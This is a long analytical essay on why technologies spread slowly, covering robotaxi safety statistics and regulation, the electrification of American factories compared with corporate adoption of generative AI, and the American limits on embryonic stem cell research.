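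California's regulator publishes much better data. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier. At its third-quarter pace, Waymo drives about 133 million miles a year in California. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), so Waymo's cars in California account for roughly one mile in 24,000. By Kurzweil's rule, a technology that first went on sale in 2020 takes three and a half years to become cheap and generally used, so self-driving cars should have reached that point by 2024.

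### Rare situations and the miles needed to prove safety

Google's cars could handle ordinary traffic by about 2012. Most of the work since then has gone into situations that individual drivers seldom meet, and it isn't finished. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, citing repeated incursions into construction zones, and that Waymo then stopped commercial freeway rides everywhere. The company had already halted freeway rides for more than two months in the summer.

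Cars in a self-driving fleet are also more likely than human drivers to fail at the same time, because they all run the same software. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left several Waymo cars stuck in the road at once. In Wuhan, more than 100 Apollo Go cars stalled on 31 March 2026, probably because of a system fault. The cars need some help even on normal days. Waymo's remote staff assisted a car about once every 200 miles in the third quarter, according to Hubbard's figures.

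Showing that a car is safe enough is a separate problem from making it safe. Deaths are rare per mile, even with human drivers. If a system kills people at a rate r per mile, the chance of seeing no deaths in n miles is e^(−rn). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below r, a company needs that chance to be no more than 5 percent, which gives

n = ln 20 / r ≈ 3 / r

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts the American traffic death rate in 2022 at 1.34 per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 224 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe. Google's cars had driven about two million miles by late 2016, after nearly eight years, and at that pace, 224 million would have taken more than 800 years. Showing that a system kills a fifth fewer people than human drivers do would take about four billion miles, and the test would still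 have only a 50% chance of succeeding.

Police-reported crashes are much more common than deaths, at about 2.1 per million miles, so a company can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers after a few million miles. But nobody can prove a low death rate before putting a large fleet on the road, so regulators have to decide without that proof.

Simulation helps engineers more than it helps regulators. The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* reports that Baidu's new system can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of simulated driving a day, which the company equates to about three years of testing by one car with a safety driver. Engineers can use it to simulate a construction zone thousands of times, but only driving on real roads can show how often cars will meet situations that the simulator leaves out.

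### Vehicles, maps and liability

The price of the equipment has fallen much as Kurzweil would expect. Lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, cost about $75,000 a unit in the early years of Google's project, and Waymo said in 2017 that it had cut that cost by 90 percent. Tesla doesn't use lidar and has begun offering its two-seat Cybercab to selected private buyers for $29,990, plus $299 a month.

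Opening a city still takes work that doesn't get cheaper so quickly. Zoox, for example, first sends out converted test cars with human drivers to map the streets, according to Reuters' *Amazon's Zoox, Alphabet's Waymo expand robotaxi services to more US cities*. Companies also need depots, chargers, cleaners, remote staff and riders. In the third quarter, Waymo's cars drove 47.9 percent of their miles in California without a rider, up from 41.1 percent in the second. Pony AI lost $68.7 million on its operations in the quarter, on revenue of $44.6 million, and companies that lose money can expand only as fast as investors will fund them.

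Liability seems to have caused less delay than people once feared. A robotaxi company owns or controls the fleet and can insure it, so it is usually clear who should pay. Pricing that insurance is difficult because a good record in sunny Phoenix may not carry over to a snowy city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses this problem. In China, insurers already have enough data to compete on price. Pony AI says that insuring one of its newest cars costs about 40 percent as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50 percent in 2025.

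### Washington, New York and Texas

The law keeps driverless taxis off the streets of Washington, D.C. Waymo announced in 2025 that it would open there in 2026. It has tested in the city for two years and driven over 300,000 miles, but the law requires a human at the wheel. FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* describes a bill that would allow service by 2028, about two years later than Waymo planned, with at most 800 vehicles across all companies. Unions fear for the jobs of taxi and rideshare drivers, and the bill would give rideshare drivers the right to organise.

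New York has no date for driverless cars. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting cities such as Buffalo and Albany opt into driverless trials, with a $1 million fee for companies, but dropped the plan in February 2026. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Streetsblog Empire State) attributes the plan's defeat to an alliance of labor unions, safety advocates and an Uber-backed drivers' guild. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) also names the city's mayor and taxi lobby as opponents.

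Texas, by contrast, passed a law in 2017 that allowed cars to drive without a human on board, years before the technology was ready. The law also barred cities from adding their own rules. Cruise brought the first driverless service to Austin in December 2022, more than five years later. Tesla didn't start its service there until June 2025, and it still put an employee in every car.

San Francisco lies between these extremes, and its dates allow a rough division of the delay. Brin's five years ran out in September 2017.

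| Step | Length |
|---|---|
| Until Waymo opened in Phoenix, where the law was no obstacle | 37 months |
| Until it applied to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco | 26 months |
| Until California's utilities commission, which licenses taxi services, agreed in August 2023 | 8 months |
| Until Waymo let in everyone without a waiting list in June 2024 | 10 months |

The commission's decision took about a tenth of the 81 months. Earlier permits may have added to the delay, though Waymo's engineers were improving the cars while they waited. So for the first users, the delay was mostly technical. New Yorkers could ride in driverless taxis today if the law allowed it and Waymo chose to open there, so much less of their delay is technical.

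### What the crash studies found

Waymo's own researchers have published the most detailed comparisons with human drivers. They compare the company's crashes per driverless mile with human crash rates, correcting for the many minor crashes that people never report. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of these studies, both by Kusano and colleagues. Over the first 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury per mile than human drivers, and 55 percent fewer crashes reported to the police.

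The 2025 study covered 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It is the best published comparison so far because it separates eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96 percent fewer injury crashes. There were 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re checked this with different data, the claims other people made against the company. Over 25.3 million miles, there were nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, compared with about 78 and 26 expected for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* gives these reductions as 88 and 92 percent. Compared with only the newest human-driven cars, which have automatic braking and similar aids, the reductions were still 86 and 90 percent. Claims are a useful check because they mostly concern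 crashes for which the company might be at fault.

Waymo employees wrote or co-wrote all three studies, but the results agree across two independent kinds of record, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. I consider it established that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on the city streets where they operate. The studies provide much less evidence about freeways, snow or deaths, and none about Tesla or Baidu. Baidu mentions only "an outstanding safety record" in its results.

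Waymo cars drive 47.9 percent of their miles empty, so they drive about 1.9 miles for every mile with a passenger. If their injury crashes are 80 percent rarer per mile than a human driver's, they are only about 62 percent rarer per mile with a passenger, which is the fairer comparison with someone driving their own car. That is still a big improvement, though the figures look slightly better than they should because an empty car has no one inside to be hurt.

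### Cruise in 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. Its software had misjudged the collision, so the car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. It called the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of withholding the video of the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired found that employees had tried to play the full video to officials over a poor internet connection, and had not pointed out what it showed.

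Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide within days. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. General Motors shelved the Origin, a shuttle without a steering wheel, and stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. The DMV had never permanently banned Cruise. General Motors said that building up the business would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market, so the suspension hastened a decision that the company might have made anyway because of its losses.

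California changed its rules as well. A 2024 law lets police send a company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law, since there is no driver to ticket. In 2025 the DMV proposed rules that would let it limit which roads a company's cars use, how fast they drive or how many operate, without suspending the company entirely. The freeway ban of November 2026 is a restriction of this kind, and Waymo's cars still carry passengers on city streets.

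China's regulators have restricted the whole industry. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports that regulators stopped issuing new licences after the Wuhan breakdown, so even companies not involved could not add cars or expand to new cities. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that licensing had resumed by July. Regulators had also frozen approvals for several months from late 2024, after people in Wuhan protested that the cars would put taxi drivers out of work. In California, by contrast, the other companies kept growing while Cruise was shut down.

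### Did caution save lives or cost them?

Uber's tests provide the main evidence for caution. In December 2016 the company refused to apply for a Californian test permit, lost its cars' registrations and moved them to Arizona, which had few requirements. In March 2018 one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The safety driver had been watching a video on her phone. California required companies to report their crashes and how often a human had to take over, though a permit would not have guaranteed a better driver. Caution may also protect the technology, since Uber halted its tests after Herzberg's death and sold the project in 2020.

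The opposing argument starts from deaths on ordinary roads. At the 2022 rate, the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year result in about 43,000 deaths. If driverless cars prevented 80 percent of the deaths on the miles they drive, they would save only one or two lives a year at Waymo's present scale in California, but about 340 a year if they drove 1 percent of American miles.

A year's delay at the start can cause more deaths than those numbers, because it can push the whole later expansion back by a year. Each later year then saves only as many lives as the year before would have, and the losses add up to one full year of savings at the final scale. If driverless cars eventually replaced nearly all human driving, that would be about 34,000 lives. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, similarly argued that cars only slightly safer than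 human drivers should go on sale without waiting for near-perfection.

The argument assumes that deaths fall about as much as injury crashes do, which is plausible but unproved, and that the regulator delays the expansion everywhere. A ban in one city does not do that if the company sends its cars to another city instead. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect institutions to slow AI's effects and value these institutions as a source of stability, but they give resistance to self-driving cars as an example of holding back progress.

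The two sides are mostly talking about different rules. Keeping Waymo off freeways until its cars can recognise a construction zone addresses a fault that regulators have seen, and makes some trips slower. A ban in a city where the cars have never driven without a human driver probably allows more crashes than it prevents, and the regulator learns nothing from it. Caution was easier to justify in 2018, when there was much less evidence that the cars were safer.

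### Federal and state law

The United States still has no general federal law on driverless cars. The federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, and the states decide who or what may drive them. In October, Aued (2026) wrote in *Tuesday's Headlines Do the Robot* that cities and states were filling the gap but that federal rules were needed.

Federal standards assume that a car has a driver, so a company whose design doesn't fit them needs an exemption. In July 2026, Zoox won the first exemption for paid rides in a purpose-built car without a steering wheel, with a limit of 2,500 cars a year (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*). The same month, the federal road safety agency told operators to stop their cars from getting in the way of police and ambulances.

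State law ranges from New York, where companies may only test with a driver, to Texas, which now requires state authorisation but lets companies expand quickly. California keeps adding conditions. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) describes a new law, effective July 2028, that fines companies whose cars block emergency services for more than 30 minutes. The law also requires companies to provide technicians who can go to the scene, and remote drivers based in the United States with American licences.

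Congress may soon restrict the supply of cars as well. Land Line's *Cybersecurity concerns fuel OOIDA's support for Connected Vehicle bill* (2026) reports that the House is due to consider a ban on importing internet-connected vehicles and parts from China and other "foreign adversaries". Cars already in the country could stay. Waymo's newest model, the Ojai, comes from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr and makes up a third of Waymo's registered fleet in Texas. A ban might force Waymo to find another supplier.

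## Electric motors and generative AI in companies

An American factory owner in 1890 could buy an electric motor without anyone's permission, and a company today can subscribe to an AI model within minutes. Companies have still been slow to profit from either technology, so they cause most of the delay themselves. Max More made the same point about office computers in 1998, but the case of electricity is better documented.

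The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and factories probably started using motors the next year. The large gains in American manufacturing came about forty years later, in the 1920s.

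### From line shafts to a motor on each machine

In *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), Warren Devine used engineers' reports of the time to reconstruct how factories adopted electric motors. In most factories of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned metal shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when workers were using only a few machines. A large plant had thousands of feet of shafting to oil and adjust, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

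At first, owners used electricity only to replace the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement turned the old shafts and drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now get its power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor stayed as it was. Small workshops often saved money by switching to electricity, because small steam engines wasted a lot of coal, but large plants could usually produce power more cheaply with their own steam engines.

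In the 1890s some factory owners divided their machines into groups and gave each group a motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Workers could switch off the power to an idle department, and a broken shaft stopped only one group. Factories typically used 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a product, so this saved less than 1 percent of that cost.

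The last step was to put a motor on each machine, which engineers call unit drive. This took five to seven times as much motor capacity as sharing motors, because each motor had to handle its machine's maximum load. A shared motor only had to handle the average load of its group, since the machines seldom all worked hard at once.

In return, the owner could remove the shafts, redesign the building and arrange the machines in the order that work passed through them. Because the roof no longer had to carry heavy shafting, the building could be lighter and have only one floor. Overhead cranes could move materials through the space that belts used to fill. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that manufacturers had told him output often rose by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Owners who only attached a motor to the old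 shafts got almost none of these benefits.

### Why owners kept their steam engines

The figures below come from *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, which Devine wrote a year earlier. The second and fourth columns cover the engines and water wheels that drove machines directly, and the motors that replaced them.

| Year | Electric motors (million horsepower) | Electric share | Engines and water wheels (million horsepower) | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) |
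|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.02 | under 1% | 5.8 | 127 |
| 1899 | 0.5 | 5% | 9.4 | 146 |
| 1909 | 4.6 | 25% | 14.0 | 167 |
| 1919 | 15.6 | 53% | 13.8 | 187 |
| 1929 | 33.8 | 78% | 9.3 | 322 |

The electric share rose from 5 to 53 percent between 1899 and 1919, but factories had almost half as much of the old kind of power again at the end of those twenty years as at the beginning. Owners were adding motors as industry grew and keeping most of their engines. They retired about a third of the old capacity in the 1920s, the decade in which output per hour rose by 72 percent. (The electric share for 1929 is somewhat flattering, since unit drive takes more motor capacity to do the same work.)

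David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain the slow start mainly by the fact that it did not pay to replace a factory that still worked. The owner had already paid for the old factory and could not get that money back by closing it. The sensible comparison was therefore between the yearly cost of running the old factory and the full yearly cost of a new one, including the cost of building it. The owner should replace the factory when

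R_old > R_new + cK

where R_old and R_new are the yearly running costs, K is the price of the new factory, and c is the share of that price that the owner has to recover each year to cover interest and wear.

Suppose an old factory with line shafts costs $100,000 a year to run. An electric factory that makes the same goods costs $70,000 a year to run and $500,000 to build, and c is 10 percent. Its full cost is $70,000 + $50,000 = $120,000 a year, so the owner keeps the old factory even though the electric one is 30 percent cheaper to run. If a new factory with line shafts costs $400,000 to build, its full cost is $140,000 a year, so a newcomer who has no factory builds the electric one.

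The owner of the old factory will eventually switch to electricity. If repairs add $2,000 a year to the old factory's running cost, the owner will switch in about ten years. If better designs and cheaper power bring the electric factory's running cost below $50,000, switching is worthwhile immediately.

After about 1914, large regional power stations began selling electricity much more cheaply, so fewer factories had to generate their own. The end of mass immigration from Europe also pushed industrial wages, relative to other prices, 50 to 70 percent above their level of a decade earlier, which made it expensive to run a factory that wasted labor. In manufacturing, total factor productivity (output relative to all the labor and equipment used) grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, after about three decades below 1 percent. David and Wright attribute part of this faster growth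 to the new labor market, so electricity doesn't account for all of it.

### Factories near cheap power

Newer research suggests that expensive electricity caused more of the delay, and slow reorganisation less of it, than David thought. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues compared industries across large urban US counties from 1890 to 1940 in *Powering Up Productivity* (2020). At first, sending electricity over long distances was difficult or very expensive, so factories near hydroelectric plants had a great advantage. Industries that used a lot of power had more to gain from electricity. If electricity raised productivity quickly, the gap between power-intensive industries and the rest should have grown faster near hydroelectric plants than elsewhere.

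The researchers found this effect as early as 1900. By 1920, among factories within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant, productivity had increased 10 percent faster in an industry that used a lot of power than in one that used little. Within ten years of getting electricity, these factories had also bought more machinery per worker and changed the mix of skills they hired. When the researchers left out location and compared only industries, they found the same long delay that David had found.

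In *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), Will Damron studied individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 and found support for both explanations. Factories near hydroelectric plants were more likely to electrify. Incorporated companies were too, probably because they could raise money more easily. But established manufacturers had money tied up in old equipment, which kept them from taking full advantage of electricity.

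The forty years therefore seem to combine two delays. Most factories waited a long time for cheap power, then took perhaps ten years or less to reorganise. Only the second delay has a close parallel in AI, because a company with an internet connection can usually buy a new model soon after its release, wherever the data centre is.

### The productivity dip

A company that changes its methods must spend money on reorganisation, training and equipment before the new technology pays. Economists call this complementary investment, and much of it never appears in the accounts as investment. Suppose a company with 100 employees sells $10 million of goods a year, then assigns ten employees to redesign its procedures around AI. Sales fall to $9 million, so measured output per person drops from $100,000 to $90,000. Two years later the ten employees return to their old jobs, and the new procedures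 raise sales to $12 million, or $120,000 per person.

Measured productivity has fallen by 10 percent and then risen by a third. In 2021 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern a productivity J-curve, after the shape of the graph. Part of the dip is a measurement error, because the statistics left out something valuable that the ten people were producing.

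American manufacturers that adopted AI also had a dip in productivity. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used two Census Bureau surveys, for 2017 and 2021, along with other records of tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. They scored each plant on its use of AI. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher, roughly a typical difference between plants, had 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity, even after the researchers allowed for many other differences. A second method, meant to isolate the effect of AI itself, gave a loss of about 44 percent, but this applies only to businesses that were on the edge of adopting, and the researchers warn that it is not typical. Plants with AI also held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs, so adopting AI had clearly disrupted their work.

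Early adopters grew faster later on. Among younger plants, the same difference in AI use was associated with about 2 percent more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Older plants had most of the losses, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well. This differs from the case of electric motors, where a factory owner of 1910 lost money by keeping the old system of shafts.

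The later gains are slightly overstated because they exclude businesses that failed during the dip. The researchers also did not know exactly when each plant had started using AI, so they could not say how long a dip lasts. The surveys predate OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and concern systems that make predictions and recommendations from data, for example by spotting defects in photographs of finished products. Even these were uncommon in 2021, when 22.8 percent of plants used any AI, according to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

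### How many companies use AI

ChatGPT made generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, available to anyone with a browser. Surveys since then have found that anywhere from about 5 percent to 88 percent of companies use AI, depending on the date, the wording of the question and the kind of company surveyed.

The Census Bureau asks a sample of about 1.2 million American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share that had at 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and May 2026. By July it had reached 21.7 percent, according to an analysis by the office company WeWork that Poets&Quants for Undergrads reported in *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*.

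A change in the survey question makes the rise since 2025 look steeper than it was. Until autumn 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out companies that used it only for marketing or accounts. It now asks about any business function. The Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, compares the 10 percent of companies that reported using AI under the old question in September 2025 with the 17.3 percent under the new one in November. But adoption was growing quickly even under the old question, with the share rising by 68 percent in a year, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

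AI use varies a lot by industry. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts the share of companies using AI in early May at 39.7 percent in the information sector, 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, and about 14 percent in retail. Large companies use AI more than small ones, so the share of workers whose employers use AI is higher than the share of companies that use it. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the 18 percent of companies that used AI last winter employed 32 percent of workers.

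These figures include any use of AI, so a company counts as a user if one employee drafts an advertisement with a chatbot. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found even wider use in *Firm Data on AI*. They surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and 69 percent of the firms used AI, most often to generate text.

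Everyday use is much more limited. More than two thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week, but average use was only 1.5 hours, or about 4 percent of a forty-hour week. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 percent of the American firms that used AI did so in three or fewer of the fifteen business functions the Census Bureau asked about. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and also found adoption "widespread but shallow". Most companies had bought subscriptions but little new equipment.

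An AI subscription needs no new building and replaces no machinery, so by the replacement rule companies should try AI quickly, and they have. But a subscription on its own changes about as little as a motor in the basement of a textile mill. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89 percent of executives said AI had made no difference to their firm's sales per employee in the past three years, and more than 90 percent reported no effect on employment. An earlier summary of *Firm Data on AI* put the share reporting no effect at over 80 percent. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent in total, while American executives expected 2.25 percent.

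Redesigned work is harder to detect. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, looked for it in the annual reports of the roughly 500 large American companies in the S&P 500 index. The law forbids companies to make materially false statements in these reports, so the researchers expected less exaggeration than in advertising. They had an AI model score each company from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI at the core of its strategy and operations) and checked the results by hand. In 2025, 11 percent of companies scored 5. Another 10 percent scored 4, meaning they used AI in production and expected it to affect their finances. In 2022, 5 percent of companies scored 4 or 5.

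Even the 11 percent is probably too high as a measure of redesigned work. Technology companies make up two thirds of that group, and a company like Meta can score 5 partly because it puts AI into the products it sells. Among banks, 85 percent were at the pilot stage and none scored 5. Nearly half of utilities showed no current use of AI.

The profit figures resemble a J-curve. Technology companies with a score of 1 had an average profit margin of 14.4 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for those with a score of 3 and 17.4 percent for those with a score of 5. But these averages compare different companies over ten years, and profitable companies may find it easier to invest in AI. The researchers found no link between AI adoption and revenue per employee.

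Generative AI provides another check of Kurzweil's rule for the lag between expensive early use and cheap, general use. The technology reached the public in late 2022, and the rule gives a lag of just under three years, which ended in the autumn of 2025. The rule was fairly accurate for individuals. ChatGPT had a free version from the start, and several studies cited by Yotzov and colleagues estimate that about half of people use AI. But only 17.3 percent of American businesses were using it in November 2025, and far fewer had reorganised around it.

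Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, considers this pattern completely ordinary. Early users show others what a tool can do, and most people wait until its usefulness is obvious and somebody can explain it to them. The surveys fit this account, though AI has got through the first stage quickly. About a fifth of American businesses were using it less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, while electric motors took about 26 years to supply a quarter of factory power. This comparison overstates how much faster AI has spread, because the electrical figure measures how much work the motors could do, while a business counts as using AI if it does so just once in two weeks.

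### Software as the fast case

Programmers have changed their work much faster. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its AI model Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Other software companies also seem well ahead of the rest of the economy. In the study by Yu and colleagues, 70 percent of software and services companies scored 5.

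Generative AI is easier to adopt in software than in most other work. Code is already text on a computer, so an AI model can read, change and run it without a robot or a new building. Automatic tests catch many mistakes within minutes, and programmers can usually restore the previous version. A hospital or a bank often learns of a mistake later and cannot undo it so easily. Programmers can also build the tools that connect AI to their own work, while an accounts department has to wait for someone else to build them.

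Anthropic is an extreme case even among software companies. Its staff make the model, know its weaknesses and can improve it when it fails at their own tasks. The company was founded in 2021, so it has few old systems to work around. Its figure also measures who wrote the code, not how much more useful software the company produces.

That difference matters because someone still has to decide what to build and check the result. Suppose a team's programmers write ten changes a day and its reviewers can check twelve. If AI raises the number written to fifty, the reviewers can still check only twelve, so the team releases 20 percent more and 38 unreviewed changes pile up each day. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company that told its developers to double their output, notes that the ability to evaluate and debug AI's code is still concentrated among experienced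 developers, and that relying on AI for a long time can erode such skills. It also cites evidence that managers can undermine the gains by demanding more output without giving people time to learn the tools.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) places AI-assisted programming at the bottom of the J-curve. It argues that companies have the tools but have not yet developed good enough habits of specifying exactly what the software should do and checking that it does it. If that is right, programmers adopted AI quickly and are now making their complementary investments. They can probably make these investments faster than a factory could, because a new testing procedure is mostly software.

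### Would competition or self-fitting AI remove the delay?

Competition could push companies to adopt AI faster than they adopted electric motors. If newcomers build their business around AI and charge less, established companies will have to follow or close. The factory example shows why this may take longer than it sounds. The newcomer has to earn $120,000 a year to cover the full cost of the electric factory. The owner of the old one can sell the same goods for $119,000 and have $19,000 left after running costs. The newcomer cannot drive the old factory out of business until its own full cost falls below $100,000, and at that point the old owner would gain by replacing the factory anyway. Until then, newcomers mostly supply the growth in demand, which is consistent with how American factories added motors for twenty years while keeping their engines.

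Competition should matter more in office work. An insurance office's main cost is wages, which it must pay every year, and it has much less paid-for equipment to protect it from newcomers. If a newcomer using AI could process the same claims for $60,000 a year, including setup costs, an office that spends $100,000 could not match the newcomer's price for long. The established company would lose its investment in procedures and experience.

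There are some signs that newcomers have such an advantage. Younger firms use AI more in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, and younger plants lost less productivity in the manufacturing study. But few companies seem to be under this kind of pressure so far. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on their own sales per employee, which would be hard to explain if rivals were using AI to produce much more with the same staff, unless most of those rivals were outside the survey or too new to matter yet.

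The stronger argument is that AI can do part of the complementary investment itself. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI agent can read a company's manuals and databases, write the software that connects them, and explain the new procedure to the staff. This reduces the cost of changing over in the replacement rule. If the yearly cost of the investment in the factory example fell from $50,000 to $20,000, the new system would cost $90,000 in total and the owner would switch immediately.

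The best evidence for this view comes from software, where AI agents already adapt to a company's existing code. The company surveys cannot yet confirm or refute it, because they mostly describe 2025 and the first half of 2026, when the typical company had bought some subscriptions and changed little else. Models have since become much better at long tasks. If a company hands its reorganisation to an AI agent in late 2026, the change will not show up in annual reports until 2027.

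Some of the work would remain even with a perfect AI consultant. Managers would still have to decide who answers for mistakes made with AI, and staff would have to know what the company wants from them. Yu and colleagues cite a finding that workers who clearly understand their employer's plan for AI are more likely to use AI often. Companies also depend on suppliers and customers, who may not accept work from a system they don't trust.

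Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have modelled how quickly industries should adopt a new technology that might cause serious damage. If nobody knows how likely the damage is, it is best for some industries to start early while others watch. Each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer, so adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. In their model, adoption should be slower when a technology is improving faster and could do more damage. More capable AI would make reorganisation cheaper, but by this reasoning it would also give careful companies a better reason to wait.

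## Stem cells, genetically modified crops and nuclear power

Factory owners were slow to use electric motors properly even though they needed no government permit. Governments did restrict stem cell research, genetically modified crops and nuclear reactors. Kurzweil cited the first two in 2005 as evidence that progress flows around regulation like water around stones. By January 2020 he had gone further, and *Responses to contrarianism in AI* quotes him as claiming that nobody had seen such technologies "held up for one week" by ethical debates.

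### The American limits on stem cell research

Pluripotent stem cells can turn into almost any kind of cell in the body, so doctors hope to use them to replace damaged tissue. Researchers first grew them from human embryos in 1998. Extracting the cells destroys the embryo, which some people consider unacceptable.

In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal money for human embryonic stem cell research for the first time, but only for work on 21 cell lines that already existed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*. Scientists who wanted to work on newer lines had to raise private or state money, and often had to set up a second laboratory with its own staff and equipment. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* quotes Fred Gage, a brain researcher at the Salk Institute in San Diego, who was limiting his effort in the field because it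 took so much time. The government lifted the limits in March 2009, after seven years and seven months.

In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) used citations to estimate how much American scientists were contributing to the field, compared with what they would have contributed without the policy. American research fell 35 to 40 percent below that expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003. A shortfall of that size over two or three years amounts to roughly one year of lost American work. Furman and colleagues also found that scientists at elite institutions and those with foreign partners then led a recovery.

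Other researchers found even less of an effect. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, concluded that after a brief lag the field kept pace with similar areas of research. Several states had started paying for it, and Americans worked more with colleagues in countries that had no such limits. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* found no fall in the American share of the world's publications. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, in The Scientist, argued that the limits had increased total funding by drawing in states, companies and charities. That is harder to establish, because nobody knows how much of the money would have come without the limits.

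Kurzweil was therefore nearly right about American research as a whole, but less so about individual scientists, because those without rich donors or foreign partners had few ways around the limits.

### From reprogrammed cells to treatments

Kurzweil also expected scientists to find other methods, and they did within a year. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University announced that he had turned ordinary mouse cells into pluripotent ones, and in 2007 he did the same with human cells. Making these induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells requires no embryo. But Yamanaka chose the genes he tested largely because they were important in embryonic stem cells, so his method built on the research it later partly replaced. If every government had stopped embryonic research in 1998, iPS cells would probably have come later too.

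Treatments took much longer. Jiji Press' *Japan OKs World's 1st iPS Cell Treatments* reports that Japan conditionally approved two treatments made from iPS cells in March 2026. One is a thin sheet of heart muscle cells that surgeons attach to a failing heart, and the other is nerve cells for people with Parkinson's disease. Surgeons performed the first heart sheet operation covered by public health insurance in late September, according to Japan Today's *1st public insurance-covered iPS heart sheet surgery conducted in Japan*. No regulator seems to have approved a treatment made from embryonic stem cells.

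The Japanese approvals are based on very little evidence. Antena 3's *Japonia a aprobat primele medicamente regenerative care folosesc celule iPS* reports that eight patients received the heart sheet in trials and seven received the nerve cells. The manufacturers now have seven years to collect data on 75 heart-sheet patients and 35 nerve-cell patients. Under the rules for most drugs, both treatments would still be years from sale.

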